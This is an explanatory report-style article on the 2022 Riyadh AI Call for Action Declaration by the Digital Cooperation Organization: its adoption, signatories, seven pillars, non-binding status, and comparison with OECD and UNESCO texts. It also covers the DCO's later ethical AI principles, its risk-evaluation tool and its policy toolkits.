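# The Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration of 2022

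## How the declaration was adopted and who signed it

The Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration (RAICA) is a statement on artificial intelligence that eleven governments adopted in Riyadh on 13 September 2022. They were then the entire membership of the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), a young intergovernmental body based in the same city. The declaration sets out, under seven pillars, how they wanted to use AI for development and share its benefits. The DCO (2026) used the wording "Call to Action" for the same text when it announced a guidebook for policymakers.

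### The Digital Cooperation Organization

Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia launched the DCO in November 2020. According to the launch announcement, *Five nations unite to launch the Digital Cooperation Organization* (Kyodo News PR Wire, 2020), they wanted closer cooperation on innovation and faster growth of the digital economy, with particular attention to women, young people and entrepreneurs. The organization has a council of ministers, a general assembly and a secretariat. Its Secretary-General is Deemah AlYahya of Saudi Arabia, whose appointment the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) reported in *Saudi Arabia elected president Digital Cooperation Organization*.

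Sources disagree about how many countries founded the DCO. Arab News' *Global digital body DCO pledges during Riyadh summit to promote social prosperity* (2022) lists seven, adding Nigeria and Oman to the five above, as does Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia's Global AI Summit*. According to the DCO's own documents, the number is five. The final declaration of its February 2025 general assembly describes growth "from 5 to 16 Member States" (DCO, 2025), and AlYahya spoke of five launching countries in the DCO's *Eight Countries to Join the Digital Cooperation Organization in Landmark Expansion* (2026).

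The figure of seven dates from April 2021, when the DCO announced that Oman and Nigeria were joining "as founding members" (Oman Observer, *DCO to support regional digital economy*, 2021), although the organization had been founded about five months earlier. The DCO's ministers also first met that April, which may be why DCO's *Council Declaration* (2024) dates the organization's beginning to 2021 rather than 2020.

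Djibouti, Morocco and Rwanda joined next. Cyprus followed in July 2022 as the eleventh member and the first from the European Union, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus is first EU member to join Digital Cooperation Organisation* (2022). RAICA was signed only weeks later.

The DCO was also seeking recognition at the time. In June 2022 nine of its members asked the UN General Assembly to admit it as an observer. The Assembly's legal committee approved a draft resolution to that effect on 3 November, without a vote, according to the record of the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. RAICA came between the request and the committee's approval. The record shows no link between the declaration and the request, but a joint position on AI was useful to a two-year-old organization.

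### The summit and the signing

The declaration was adopted at the second Global AI Summit, held in Riyadh from 13 to 15 September 2022 under the theme "Artificial Intelligence for the Good of ...". The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the government body in charge of the kingdom's data and AI policy, hosted the summit. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs SDAIA's board and was the summit's patron. The programme covered eight fields, including healthcare, energy, transportation and culture.

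The attendance figures come from the host, SDAIA. It expected 10,000 participants when it opened the event, according to PR Newswire's *The 2022 Global AI Summit Begins* (2022). In its closing release, AAP's *The Global AI Summit Wraps Up in Riyadh* (2022), SDAIA put the turnout at more than 15,000, with over 200 speakers from more than 90 countries. The public relations firm Edelman distributed that release for a representative of SDAIA, and the Australian news agency AAP republished it but did not help write it.

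On Tuesday 13 September, the opening day of the summit, ministers from the DCO's member states agreed at a roundtable to adopt the declaration, and they signed it the same day. The state-run Saudi Press Agency reported the news that day, in a story that appeared in Saudi Gazette as *DCO adopts Riyadh AI Declaration at the Global AI Summit* (2022). SDAIA's English-language announcement appeared on PR Newswire on 14 September as *Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) announces Riyadh AI Declaration* (2022).

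How the text came about is much less clear. SDAIA wrote in its closing release that the member states had "finalized and signed" the declaration on the opening day. "Finalized" may mean that some of the wording was still open when the ministers met, but one verb in a press release is weak evidence. Neither SDAIA nor the Saudi Press Agency named the ministers who signed, or explained who had drafted the text and whether anyone had objected to parts of it. Other news reports don't supply these details either. The Saudi Press Agency's version matches SDAIA's announcement almost word for word, including the quotation from AlYahya, and Arab News also worked from a press release. These reports are best treated as a single account from the organizers.

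The DCO lists RAICA under June 2024 on its *Annual reports and declarations* web page. That is presumably when the secretariat posted the document, since the press had reported the adoption almost two years earlier.

The DCO's member states adopted and signed the declaration, and the DCO drew up the list of measures for putting it into practice. SDAIA, an agency of one signatory state, is not a party to the declaration. It ran the conference where the declaration was adopted and signed, and publicized the result as it did the summit's other announcements. This is why the source line at the foot of the press release reads SDAIA, although the headline names the DCO as the body announcing the declaration.

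The DCO has close ties to Saudi Arabia, which co-founded it, houses its headquarters and supplied its Secretary-General. Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister who chaired the first meeting of the DCO's ministers in 2021, also spoke for the kingdom at the summit's opening. The public therefore learned about RAICA in September 2022 largely through Saudi official channels, even though ten other governments had signed it.

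SDAIA counted more than 40 partnerships and memorandums of understanding at the summit. In its closing release, it highlighted RAICA and two other items, Saudi Arabia's decision to join a World Bank partnership on digital development and a Saudi scheme with Google Cloud to train 25,000 women over five years. RAICA was the only one of the three that a group of governments had put their names to.

RAICA is easy to confuse with Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles, which the country unveiled the same day at the opening of the summit. SDAIA designed the principles as a practical guide to handling ethical questions at each stage of building an AI system. They are a national framework, which the DCO did not write and the other ten signatories of RAICA did not adopt by signing the declaration. (The DCO's own ethical principles date from 2025.) RAICA is also distinct from the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial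 Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), by SDAIA and the Islamic world's educational, scientific and cultural organization, ICESCO.

### Signatories and later members

The eleven signatories were Bahrain, Cyprus, Djibouti, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Nigeria, Oman, Pakistan, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. SDAIA and the Saudi Press Agency both named Cyprus as a signatory, but Arab News and Access Partnership left it out when they listed the states that had recently joined the DCO.

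Only DCO member states signed the declaration. No company, civil society group or university did, although executives from Aramco and Microsoft Research spoke at the summit. Such bodies can become DCO observers, which the DCO describes as a consultative role without a vote. By early 2025 the DCO had 44 observers from business, academia, civil society and other international organizations, but observer status does not make them parties to RAICA.

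Five more states have joined the DCO since the signing. The Gambia and Ghana joined in February 2023, according to Oman Observer's *Two new member states join DCO* (2023). Bangladesh, Greece and Qatar brought total membership to sixteen by the end of January 2024. Qatar had signed the organization's charter the month before, according to DCO's *Qatar Signs the Digital Cooperation Organization Charter* (2023).

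| Joined the DCO | States | Signed RAICA in September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| April 2021 | Nigeria, Oman | Yes |
| Between April 2021 and July 2022 | Djibouti, Morocco, Rwanda | Yes |
| July 2022 | Cyprus | Yes |
| February 2023 | The Gambia, Ghana | No |
| Between February 2023 and January 2024 | Bangladesh, Greece, Qatar | No |

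There is no sign that the five newcomers ever acceded to RAICA. The obvious place to record an accession would have been the final declaration of February 2025, in which ministers from all sixteen states reviewed the organization's work on AI at some length. They adopted new ethical principles and endorsed two toolkits, but did not mention RAICA.

The DCO's *Principles for Ethical AI* (2025) presents RAICA as a set of shared commitments of "the Member States", without distinguishing the eleven that signed from the five that joined later. The DCO's *Rights by Design* (2025), a report on AI and human rights, describes the member states as having signed in 2022, which is true only of those that were members then. The secretariat most likely treats RAICA as DCO policy, so a new member accepts it along with the organization's other policies. That would give Greece or Ghana a political connection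 to the text without making either a signatory.

The same question will soon come up for more countries. In August 2026 the DCO's council approved eight candidates for membership: Albania, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Lebanon, Palestine, Syria and Zambia.

### What adoption obliges a state to do

RAICA almost certainly creates no legal obligations for the states that endorsed it. Lawyers call such statements and standards soft law.

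Joining the DCO, by comparison, is a legal act. To become a member, each of the eight candidates must complete its national procedures and then deposit an instrument of accession, the formal document by which a state takes on the obligations of an existing agreement. Lebanon's minister Kamal Shehadi signed the DCO Charter in Riyadh in September 2026, but this only cleared the way to full membership (Cyprus Mail, *Lebanon signs DCO Charter, expanding regional digital ties with Cyprus*, 2026).

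Neither SDAIA nor the DCO has described any such procedure for RAICA. Ministers agreed to it at a roundtable and signed it at a conference. Statements about the signing also described aims. AlYahya said that the members were reaffirming a "shared desire", and SDAIA called the text a long-term vision. Both SDAIA and the Saudi Press Agency reported that member countries "will push to" carry out measures such as teaching AI literacy and adopting ethical guidelines, wording that leaves governments a good deal of discretion.

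States can call a binding treaty a declaration, so whether RAICA is binding depends on whether they meant to create legal obligations. Some texts settle this explicitly. The Riyadh Declaration of December 2024, a separate document from the UN's Internet Governance Forum that the Saudi communications ministry MCIT (2024) published, states that it "is not legally binding". For RAICA, the conclusion that it is not binding rests on how the states made it and how the DCO has described it since. In *Rights by Design*, the DCO uses the term "soft law" for the principles and guidelines in that report, and recommends them as one part of a mix of regulatory approaches. The same description fits RAICA.

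A signatory that never writes ethical guidelines for AI would fail to keep a promise but would not break a treaty. Companies in the eleven countries acquired no new duties on 13 September 2022, and would do so only if their own governments passed laws. Access Partnership, advising industry after the summit, wrote that member states "need to" improve their digital infrastructure and draw up guidelines. Carrying out the declaration would take those steps, but nobody can enforce them.

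Soft law can still matter politically. Once a minister has signed a declaration, the other signatories can cite the signature, and it is more awkward for that government to oppose later work along the same lines. A secretariat can also cite it as grounds for starting such work. The DCO has used RAICA in this way. It calls the declaration its "reference" for developing and deploying AI responsibly, and it presented *Rights by Design* as a report in line with the commitments of 2022.

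## What the seven pillars ask for

The signatories of RAICA set a single objective for all seven pillars, "AI for the good of humanity", which echoes the theme of the summit. A passage that reads like the declaration's preamble appears in *Distribution Copy of AI Bill of Rights Team Deliverable* (2024), a survey of AI policy by the Research Data Alliance (RDA), an international network that promotes data sharing in research. According to this passage, leaders must ensure that AI serves only to benefit people and the planet, and the principles under each pillar should let everyone enjoy the benefits while nobody suffers harm.

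The DCO hosts the full declaration on its website, but this section is based on official summaries. The most detailed is the Saudi Press Agency's story in Saudi Gazette, which gives each pillar a sentence or two. SDAIA's release on PR Newswire has only the headings. Summaries this short must leave out a lot, so the declaration may cover subjects they don't mention.

### The pillars one by one

**Digital divide.** The digital divide is the gap between people or countries that have digital access and skills and those that do not. The signatories wanted to close it for people of every gender, race, ethnicity and socio-economic status, mainly through education that increases expertise, technical literacy and public understanding of AI. They also wanted AI solutions for marginalized communities, and help for countries to finance and build advanced digital infrastructure. These two aims appear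 in the next paragraph of the Saudi Gazette story, which has no heading but probably belongs to this pillar, since the story would otherwise have eight items for seven pillars. The summary does not list the countries that would provide or receive the infrastructure help.

**Underprivileged communities.** The signatories wanted to use AI to end poverty and hunger through economic growth, start another agricultural revolution and give everyone better access to education and healthcare. The first four of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which all UN members adopted in 2015, cover the same areas. Those goals have numerical targets and a 2030 deadline, but the summary of this pillar has neither. It also doesn't describe how AI would be used in farming or healthcare.

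**Digital development.** This pillar covers sustainable cities, connectivity, the supply of devices, retraining for individuals and financial support for national AI start-ups. A government could provide that support through grants, tax relief or a state investment fund, which would differ greatly in cost. The pillar overlaps with the digital divide pillar on skills and infrastructure, but it focuses more on building a country's digital economy than on reaching the people left out of it.

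**Fairness and non-discrimination.** This is the only pillar mainly about preventing harm. The signatories wanted safeguards to stop algorithms from discriminating by race, ethnicity, culture, religion "and more", and they wanted the use of AI to follow legal guidelines. The summary does not specify the safeguards, which could include testing a hiring system before a company uses it, or a right of appeal for people refused a loan by a bank's software.

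The part about legal guidelines also depends on what guidelines a country has. According to DCO's *AI Global Practices Report* (2025), Djibouti and Kuwait had no formal national AI strategy almost three years after signing, and Morocco and Pakistan were still developing their policies or strategies. General laws against discrimination can also cover AI, but a government without an AI strategy is less likely to have worked out how those laws apply.

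The innovation pillar is the vaguest of the seven. It encourages individuals, organizations and nations to innovate for human benefit and promises them "the necessary tools", which could mean computing power, data, money or training.

**Climate change.** The signatories wanted to use AI for conservation, green energy, clean water, power efficiency and waste reduction. The summary does not cover the electricity and water that AI itself consumes.

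**International cooperation.** The signatories would develop shared global standards and regulations for the ethical use of AI, collaborate on research and work with "stakeholders" to carry out the declaration. Eleven states cannot set global standards by themselves, so they would have to take part in larger bodies that write them, or agree on common rules and hope that others follow.

### The action areas

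The DCO's measures for carrying out the seven pillars fall into seven action areas, which do not correspond exactly to the pillars. The table groups the pillars and action areas by subject, and its last column suggests evidence that an outsider could look for. The grouping and the suggested evidence are this report's, not the DCO's.

| Action area | Closest pillars | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
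| Give all individuals the resources for AI literacy | Digital divide, digital development | Share of the population with access to training |
| Work with organizations on using AI to advance human rights | Fairness, underprivileged communities | Joint projects and their results |
| Improve digital infrastructure | Digital divide, digital development | Internet coverage, computing capacity |
| Adopt comprehensive ethical guidelines for AI | Fairness, international cooperation | Published guidelines |
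| Develop AI-supported initiatives on global challenges | Underprivileged communities, climate change | Projects on hunger, health or similar problems |
| Use AI to reduce human impact on the climate | Climate change | Energy saved or emissions avoided |
| Set up multilateral collaboration to speed up access to AI | International cooperation, digital divide | Joint programmes and the countries that gained access |

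Neither the innovation pillar nor the promise of money for start-ups has a corresponding action area. The action area on human rights covers using AI to advance rights, for example with a translation tool that helps people follow a court hearing. It does not cover protecting people from AI systems that violate their rights, which only the fairness pillar comes close to addressing.

In the official summaries, no pillar or action area has a deadline, a budget, an indicator of progress or a duty to report. The member countries are always responsible as a group, and no ministry or DCO committee is in charge. Ethical guidelines are the easiest item to check, because a government either has published some or has not, although people could still argue about whether they are "comprehensive". The climate item is much harder to check, because a country's emissions also depend on its economy and weather,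 and someone would have to work out how much of a change was due to AI.

The full text may go a little further on monitoring. In *Principles for Ethical AI*, the DCO mentions "monitoring and safeguard requirements" under the fairness pillar. Because that pillar is about fairness, these are more likely to be checks on algorithms than on whether governments keep their promises.

### An example: carrying out the digital divide pillar

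Suppose Djibouti's communications ministry decides to carry out the digital divide pillar in full. The DCO reported in 2025 that the country was prioritizing essential digital infrastructure.

The ministry would first need to know whom the divide disadvantages. That takes a survey that breaks results down by gender, ethnicity and income, and also by race if the ministry follows the pillar literally. The ministry would also have to decide which of expertise, technical literacy and public understanding to measure, since a country can train 200 machine-learning engineers without changing what a market trader knows about AI.

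Schools would then need teachers who can explain AI, and adults would need courses in Somali and Afar as well as in French and Arabic, the official languages. For marginalized communities, the ministry might commission a spoken health information service for people who cannot read. All of this depends on electricity, devices and internet connections, and building AI systems locally also takes computing power. The DCO warned in 2025 that poor access to high-performance computing and cloud services widens the digital divide. If Djibouti could not afford these things, the ministry could point to the promise to help countries finance infrastructure, but the summaries mention no fund it could apply to and no state that has to contribute.

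It would be hard to tell whether the ministry had succeeded. Suppose that in the first survey, 40% of men in the capital and 10% of rural women can use an AI tool for a simple task, and that five years later the figures are 70% and 30%. The gap has grown from 30 to 40 percentage points, but the ratio between the men's rate and the women's has fallen from 4 to 2.3. The minister could use the ratio to claim that the divide had narrowed, while a critic could use the percentage points to claim that it had widened. They could settle the disagreement only if the signatories had agreed on an indicator beforehand.

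The ministry could also do very little. If it ran one course for 50 civil servants, it could truthfully report that it had increased AI literacy, and the other signatories would have no agreed minimum to judge it against.

International indexes of AI readiness would not solve the problem, because they compare countries and much of the digital divide pillar is about groups within a country. The DCO used several of these indexes to compare its members in 2025, and found Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Cyprus in the lead while Djibouti and The Gambia were still working on their infrastructure. A better score also would not show that RAICA had caused the improvement.

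In the same report, the DCO recommended quantitative measures to track how members carry out their AI policies and what effect those policies have. It repeated the advice in *Rights by Design* for countries with more advanced AI frameworks. Neither recommendation is specifically about RAICA, but both suggest that members still lacked a good way to measure progress three years after the signing.

### Where ethics fits in

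The preamble's aim of harming nobody applies to all seven pillars, but most of their summarized content is about spreading benefits. Outside the fairness pillar, ethics appears mainly in the plan for shared international standards and the action area on ethical guidelines. In both, the signatories agreed that there should be ethical rules but left their content for later.

In *Principles for Ethical AI* (2025), the DCO named five groups of principles that it considered part of RAICA, then set out a new list of its own. It added short notes to the five groups to show which pillars they came from. Taken by order and subject, the notes match the pillars as follows.

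| Principles | Pillars | The DCO's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity and human agency | Digital divide, underprivileged communities, digital development, innovation | Links to training and reskilling; emphasis on empowering individuals |
| Transparency and explainability | Digital divide, fairness | "Should be incorporated" into data diversity and safeguards |
| Fairness, non-discrimination and equity | All seven | Safeguards against discrimination, diverse data, universal access to benefits, protection of vulnerable communities |
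| Privacy and data governance | Digital divide, fairness | "Partially implied" by requirements on handling data |
| Accountability and technical robustness | Fairness, climate change | "Implicit" in monitoring and safeguards; important for environmental decisions |

Of the five, only fairness has firm support. The case for human agency relies mostly on training programmes, but the term usually refers to people's ability to make their own decisions and overrule an AI system. The note on transparency reads as advice about what to add, which would be unnecessary if RAICA already required transparency. The importance of accountability in environmental decisions is a reason to want it, but does not show that the signatories promised it.

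Privacy is more complicated, because the DCO also noted a "critical intersection" between it and the goal of collecting diverse data. The two can conflict. For example, a developer who wants to check that a system treats ethnic groups equally may need to know people's ethnicity, which privacy rules often restrict. If RAICA encourages the data collection and only partly implies the privacy protection, governments will have to balance the two themselves.

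The notes also contain details missing from the press summaries, such as the need for data that suit different contexts and cultures, so the fairness pillar is probably more substantial than the one sentence in Saudi Gazette suggests. Still, the list of five looks like a standard one that the DCO applied to RAICA afterwards. For instance, "human agency" and "technical robustness" both appear in the DCO's summary of the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI.

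### Comparison with the OECD and UNESCO texts

Governments had already agreed on two major statements about AI when the ministers met in Riyadh. One was the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. An expert group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to do preparatory work, and the OECD's Council adopted the recommendation at ministerial level in May 2019. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments on matters such as research, skills and international cooperation.

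The other is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which covers eleven areas of policy action, including development, the environment, gender, education and health. UNESCO's 193 member states agreed to the text, which is voluntary, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). All eleven signatories of RAICA belong to UNESCO, so they had accepted this detailed text less than ten months before they signed their own.

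RAICA has much in common with the OECD and UNESCO texts, including fairness, shared benefits, education and international cooperation. It mainly adds emphasis on development, which both already covered. The OECD's first principle is about inclusive growth, and UNESCO has a policy area on development. A summary of RAICA only a few hundred words long mentions hunger, farming, clean water, devices, start-ups and finance for other countries' infrastructure. A minister from a poorer country might well find these topics closer to the daily work of government than a principle about explainability.

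The official summaries of RAICA leave out several protections found in the earlier OECD and UNESCO texts. Under the OECD principles, people should be able to understand and challenge the outcomes of AI systems, and the systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, as Digital Watch's *OECD Council adopts AI recommendations* explains. UNESCO's members agreed that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance and that a human being must always bear ultimate responsibility, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

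RAICA and UNESCO also differ on the environment. UNESCO asks states to account for the environmental impact of AI systems and their data infrastructure, and to reduce the harm. Its flyer on the Recommendation estimates that training one large model produces about 300,000 kg of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing. RAICA's climate pillar, as summarized, covers only the environmental benefits AI could bring.

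The summaries do not mention military AI or the dangers of highly capable systems either. Leaving out those dangers was common at the time, since governments paid much more attention to them only after ChatGPT came out, eleven weeks after the signing.

The signatories may have concentrated on development because they thought UNESCO had already dealt with surveillance and human responsibility. This is a guess, since the summaries do not mention UNESCO. Repeating the position on surveillance would have had some value, because UNESCO's version is voluntary and its members include countries known to use AI for surveillance, as Inter Press Service pointed out.

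Both earlier texts also provide for some follow-up. UNESCO's Recommendation has a chapter on monitoring and evaluation. The current OECD text requires a committee to report, within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that, on how governments are carrying it out. OECD (2024) is a report of this kind. Both texts are soft law, as RAICA is, so RAICA's signatories could have agreed to regular reviews without turning their declaration into a treaty.

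### Was it one of the first of its kind?

In *Rights by Design*, the DCO calls RAICA "one of the first documents of its kind" and describes it as a commitment by several nations to develop AI around human-centric values. The claim does not hold up on that description, because the older OECD and UNESCO texts also fit it.

So do other texts that the DCO itself has listed. An annex to *Principles for Ethical AI* lists fourteen multilateral frameworks, seven of which the DCO dates to before 2022. One of those seven, the G20's AI principles of 2019, is a close comparison, and Saudi Arabia is a member of the G20. Some of the others are less comparable, since one is a data protection convention and another came from privacy regulators.

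European countries had also signed a declaration on AI before RAICA. Twenty-five of them signed a Declaration of Cooperation on AI in April 2018, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). The remaining EU members signed later, so Cyprus had joined one multinational AI declaration before it signed RAICA. The European signatories also committed to assessing their progress regularly.

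RAICA was fairly early among AI statements by groups of countries mostly outside Europe and North America. It dates from 2022, while in the DCO's list the guide from the Southeast Asian group ASEAN dates from 2023 and the African Union's AI strategy from 2024. RAICA also gave development an unusually large share of its text.

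## What the DCO and its members did afterwards

RAICA seems to have had few publicly visible results for more than a year after the signing. The DCO held its next general assembly in Riyadh in February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. Ministers issued a call for action on behalf of the by then thirteen member states, covering policies and regulations, the digitization of small businesses, digital skills, and digital transformation. The press release about it, DCO's *Digital Ministers of 13 nations call for closer collaboration* (2023), does not mention AI.

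At the following assembly, in Manama on 31 January 2024, ministers recalled RAICA by name in one sentence of the DCO's declaration and repeated its aim of AI for the good of humanity. All sixteen current members took part, including the five that had joined since RAICA was signed. Those five are not signatories, and the 2024 declaration is probably the closest they have come to endorsing RAICA.

The ministers also launched a GenAI Center of Excellence, a planned network of computing facilities to help start-ups in member states produce generative AI for industries such as gaming and healthcare. DCO (2024) announced it with two other projects, one on storing a country's data safely abroad and one on online misinformation.

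### The Ethical AI Governance initiative

The DCO started its main follow-up to RAICA, the Ethical AI Governance initiative, in 2024. The DCO says the initiative is in line with RAICA and with its own strategic roadmap for 2030, which the ministers had approved three months after signing the declaration. The initiative has six objectives. The first is to put the DCO itself "at the forefront" of ethical AI governance, and others include giving members a tool for assessing the risks of AI, aligning their AI rules and training officials.

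The initiative produced what the DCO calls a toolbox, which consists of a set of principles, an online risk questionnaire called the AI Ethics Evaluator and a guidebook for policymakers, supported by two research reports. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, the DCO presented the work with Access Partnership, the consultancy that had advised industry about RAICA two years earlier. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #173 Building Ethical AI* (2024) describes the framework and the tool as the work of both organizations.

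One of the two research reports, *Responsible AI Governance*, compares AI policies inside and outside the DCO. The other, *Rights by Design*, covers the effects of AI on eight human rights, from privacy to taking part in cultural life. In the second report, the DCO found a lack of concrete legal measures against bias in AI systems, the subject of RAICA's fairness pillar. It also found that companies and universities were interested in using AI for healthcare and the environment, but that governments had little direct involvement in either. The signatories had promised work on both in 2022.

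These findings are useful evidence about RAICA because they come from the DCO, the organization with the most reason to report progress, although the DCO did not present them as a judgment on the declaration.

*Rights by Design* makes different recommendations depending on how developed a country's AI rules are. Governments at an early stage should first protect personal data and develop ethical guidelines. Those writing their first AI rules should also give people ways to report violations, such as a free hotline, and could set up an AI safety institute. Countries with advanced frameworks should add oversight and accessible complaint procedures.

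### The seven principles of 2025

Ministers from all sixteen member states adopted the DCO Principles for Ethical AI at the Dead Sea in Jordan on 19 February 2025. The vote was unanimous, according to the DCO's *Ethical AI*. The DCO wrote that the principles build on RAICA and international agreements and are not meant to be restrictive.

RAICA's influence on the DCO's principles is hard to trace. *Responsible and Ethical AI* (2025), the DCO's user guide to the Evaluator, describes how the DCO arrived at the principles without mentioning RAICA in that account. According to the guide, staff reviewed national frameworks and texts from bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and the G20, looked for recurring ideas, and consulted people in the member states.

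The table lists the pillars beside the principles, along with other DCO programmes that have similar aims. The pairings are based on subject matter and are not the DCO's own.

| RAICA pillar (2022) | Closest principle (2025) | Other DCO programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Digital divide | Fairness and non-discrimination, in part | DigiSkills Accelerator, Skills Universe |
| Underprivileged communities | Human-centred development and social benefit | WE-Elevate, for women entrepreneurs |
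| Digital development | None | STRIDE and the Model Startup Act, for start-ups |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and non-discrimination | AI Ethics Evaluator |
| Innovation | None | GenAI Center of Excellence |
| Climate change | Sustainability and environmental impact | E-Waste Management Framework |
| International cooperation | Fairness and non-discrimination, in part | IMPACT, for sharing digital government services |
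| None | Accountability | AI Ethics Evaluator |
| None | Transparency and explainability | AI Ethics Evaluator |
| None | Privacy | Data Privacy Principles |
| None | Human autonomy and oversight | AI Ethics Evaluator |

Four of the seven principles have no corresponding pillar. They cover protections that are missing or only hinted at in the summaries of RAICA. The accountability principle requires an organization to name who is responsible for an AI system at every stage and to keep testing the system. Transparency means telling people when they are dealing with AI and explaining its decisions well enough for them to challenge the outcome. The privacy principle requires consent for certain personal data, particularly sensitive data such as health records, and limits collection to what the system strictly needs. The human autonomy and oversight principle requires that people be able to correct,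 suspend or shut down a faulty system, which the DCO considers especially important in healthcare, the courts and military applications.

The principle on sustainability also fills a gap in the climate pillar by adding that developers and users should measure and reduce the energy AI consumes. It still promotes the use of AI against climate change.

RAICA's pillars are about what governments would do together, while most of the duties in the 2025 principles fall on "AI Entities", the DCO's term for organizations and people that develop or use AI. A company that builds a hiring system would find specific instructions in the principles and hardly any in the summaries of RAICA. Like RAICA, the principles are only soft law.

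### Where the development aims went

No principle is dedicated to devices, connectivity, digital infrastructure or finance for start-ups. The DCO pursues some of these aims through broader digital economy programmes. By February 2026, start-ups in its STRIDE programme had raised over $21 million, and WE-Elevate had trained more than 5,000 small businesses run by women, according to the DCO's *Kuwait Declaration* (2026). These self-reported figures cover business support and online trade. They do not show how many of the businesses used AI or whether the start-ups would have raised the money without the programme.

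The GenAI Center of Excellence was closer to RAICA, because it would have given members computing power for AI. Ministers did not mention it in their 2025 or 2026 declarations, although they reported on the data storage and misinformation work they had launched on the same day as the centre. The DCO may have renamed the centre or merged it into something else. Ministers announced no programme on hunger or farming, the subjects of RAICA's most ambitious aims, in any of their declarations from 2024 to 2026.

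There appears to be no progress report on RAICA's seven action areas. The DCO's later work most clearly matches the one on ethical guidelines, which it met at the organizational level by adopting the principles. It also offers a course on ethical AI, which partly addresses the action area on AI literacy, though the commitment was to provide resources for "all individuals". The report *Rights by Design* fits the action area on human rights only loosely, because it is mainly about protecting people from AI rather than using AI to advance their rights.

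### How the AI Ethics Evaluator works

The DCO launched the Evaluator, an online self-assessment for anyone who builds an AI system or uses one at work, including companies and government departments, in Geneva in July 2025. The DCO based the questions on the principles, which link the Evaluator to RAICA.

Users first say whether they are answering as a developer, who builds or supplies the system, or as a deployer, who uses it. They also enter their country, the type of technology, the data it processes, its field of use and how widely its effects reach. According to the user guide, the DCO collects these details for statistics, and only the choice between developer and deployer changes the questions.

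The questions cover six categories of risk: accountability and oversight, transparency, discrimination, privacy, environmental impact, and human welfare. The DCO merged accountability with human oversight to keep the questionnaire short. In one question, users select the most sensitive type of decision the system makes, from basic data processing to decisions that affect fundamental rights. Users can mark a question as not applicable.

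The answers yield two averages for each category, both on a scale from 1 to 5. One is for severity, meaning how bad the harm would be, and the other is for likelihood. The tool multiplies them:

risk score = average severity × average likelihood

The result lies between 1 and 25. A score of 1 or 2 is low, anything above 2 and up to 9 is medium, and anything above 9 is high. The scale leans towards caution, since only 3 of the 25 possible combinations of whole-number averages are low, while 12 are medium and 10 are high.

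Averaging can also understate a serious risk. Suppose an employer uses AI to screen job applicants and rates the severity and likelihood of each of the three risks that the DCO lists under discrimination. The employer gives harm to vulnerable groups 5 for severity and 4 for likelihood. The other two risks, uneven performance across groups and the use of data that stand in for a protected trait, get 1 for both. Average severity is then about 2.3 and average likelihood is 2. Multiplying them gives a score of about 4.7, which is medium, although the first risk would have scored 20 by itself.

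The DCO scores the six categories separately so that a good result in one does not make up for a bad result in another. The same reasoning applies to the risks within a category, but their scores are averaged, so a low risk can offset a high one. Another drawback is that multiplying severity by likelihood gives a very rare critical harm a 5, the same score as an almost certain trivial one.

At the end, the user receives a radar chart of the six scores, a risk level for each category and a downloadable report. Its recommendations cover areas such as system design, testing, data management and record-keeping, and become more demanding as the risk rises. For a fairness problem, the report might recommend that a developer build bias detection into the system and that a deployer switch it on and run regular checks.

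At the launch, AlYahya called ethical standards "non-negotiable", according to Arab News' *DCO launches new AI ethics tool to advance responsible technology use* (2025). However, the DCO states in the tool's disclaimer that results are neither binding guidance nor a definitive measure of risk. The results also depend on users rating their own systems honestly. An organization could use the tool's report to find problems it had overlooked, but a regulator should not accept it as proof that a system is safe.

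There appear to be no public figures on how many people have used the Evaluator. The DCO said at the launch that delegates from several member states and companies were interested in piloting it, and ministers welcomed its "deployment" in February 2026. Neither statement gives an example of a system that was changed because of the Evaluator's results.

### The Guidebook and the AI-REAL toolkit

The *Ethical AI Guidebook for Policymakers* is for the officials who have to turn principles into policy. Ministers endorsed it in February 2026, and the DCO published it that summer. It sorts policy measures into soft, medium and hard, helps governments choose among them based on how developed their AI policy is, and gives examples from healthcare, public services and education, according to DCO (2026). It also contains templates for a national AI law, for buying AI systems with public money and for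 assessing their impact on human rights.

The template for a law may turn out to be the most important part. If a parliament passed a version of it, companies in that country would have binding duties, which neither RAICA nor the principles can impose. It is too early to judge whether any parliament will do so.

AI-REAL (AI Readiness to Empowerment, Adoption, and Leadership) is a separate, broader toolkit that helps a government assess how ready the whole country is for AI. It uses 39 indicators on subjects such as policy, research, infrastructure, investment and skills. The government receives recommendations, examples from other countries and a list of initiatives in order of priority. DCO's *About AI-REAL Toolkit* describes it as a qualitative self-assessment, not a ranking. A companion guide, the AI Adoption Playbook, contains a model AI policy and an outline for a national AI strategy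 (DCO, 2025).

The DCO piloted the toolkit with Kuwait, Ghana and Jordan, and launched it in Cape Town in October 2025. By February 2026 its web portal was operating in eight member states, half the membership. This is the best available figure for the reach of any of these tools, but it is weak evidence of their effect. The ministers did not name the eight states or report how many had completed an assessment or changed a policy afterwards.

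AI-REAL is the closest thing the DCO has built to the indicators that RAICA lacks. A government could repeat the assessment every few years to see whether its infrastructure or skills had improved. But like the international indexes, AI-REAL measures readiness for AI in general, not progress on poverty, marginalized communities or the climate.

### What the secretariat and the ministers cite

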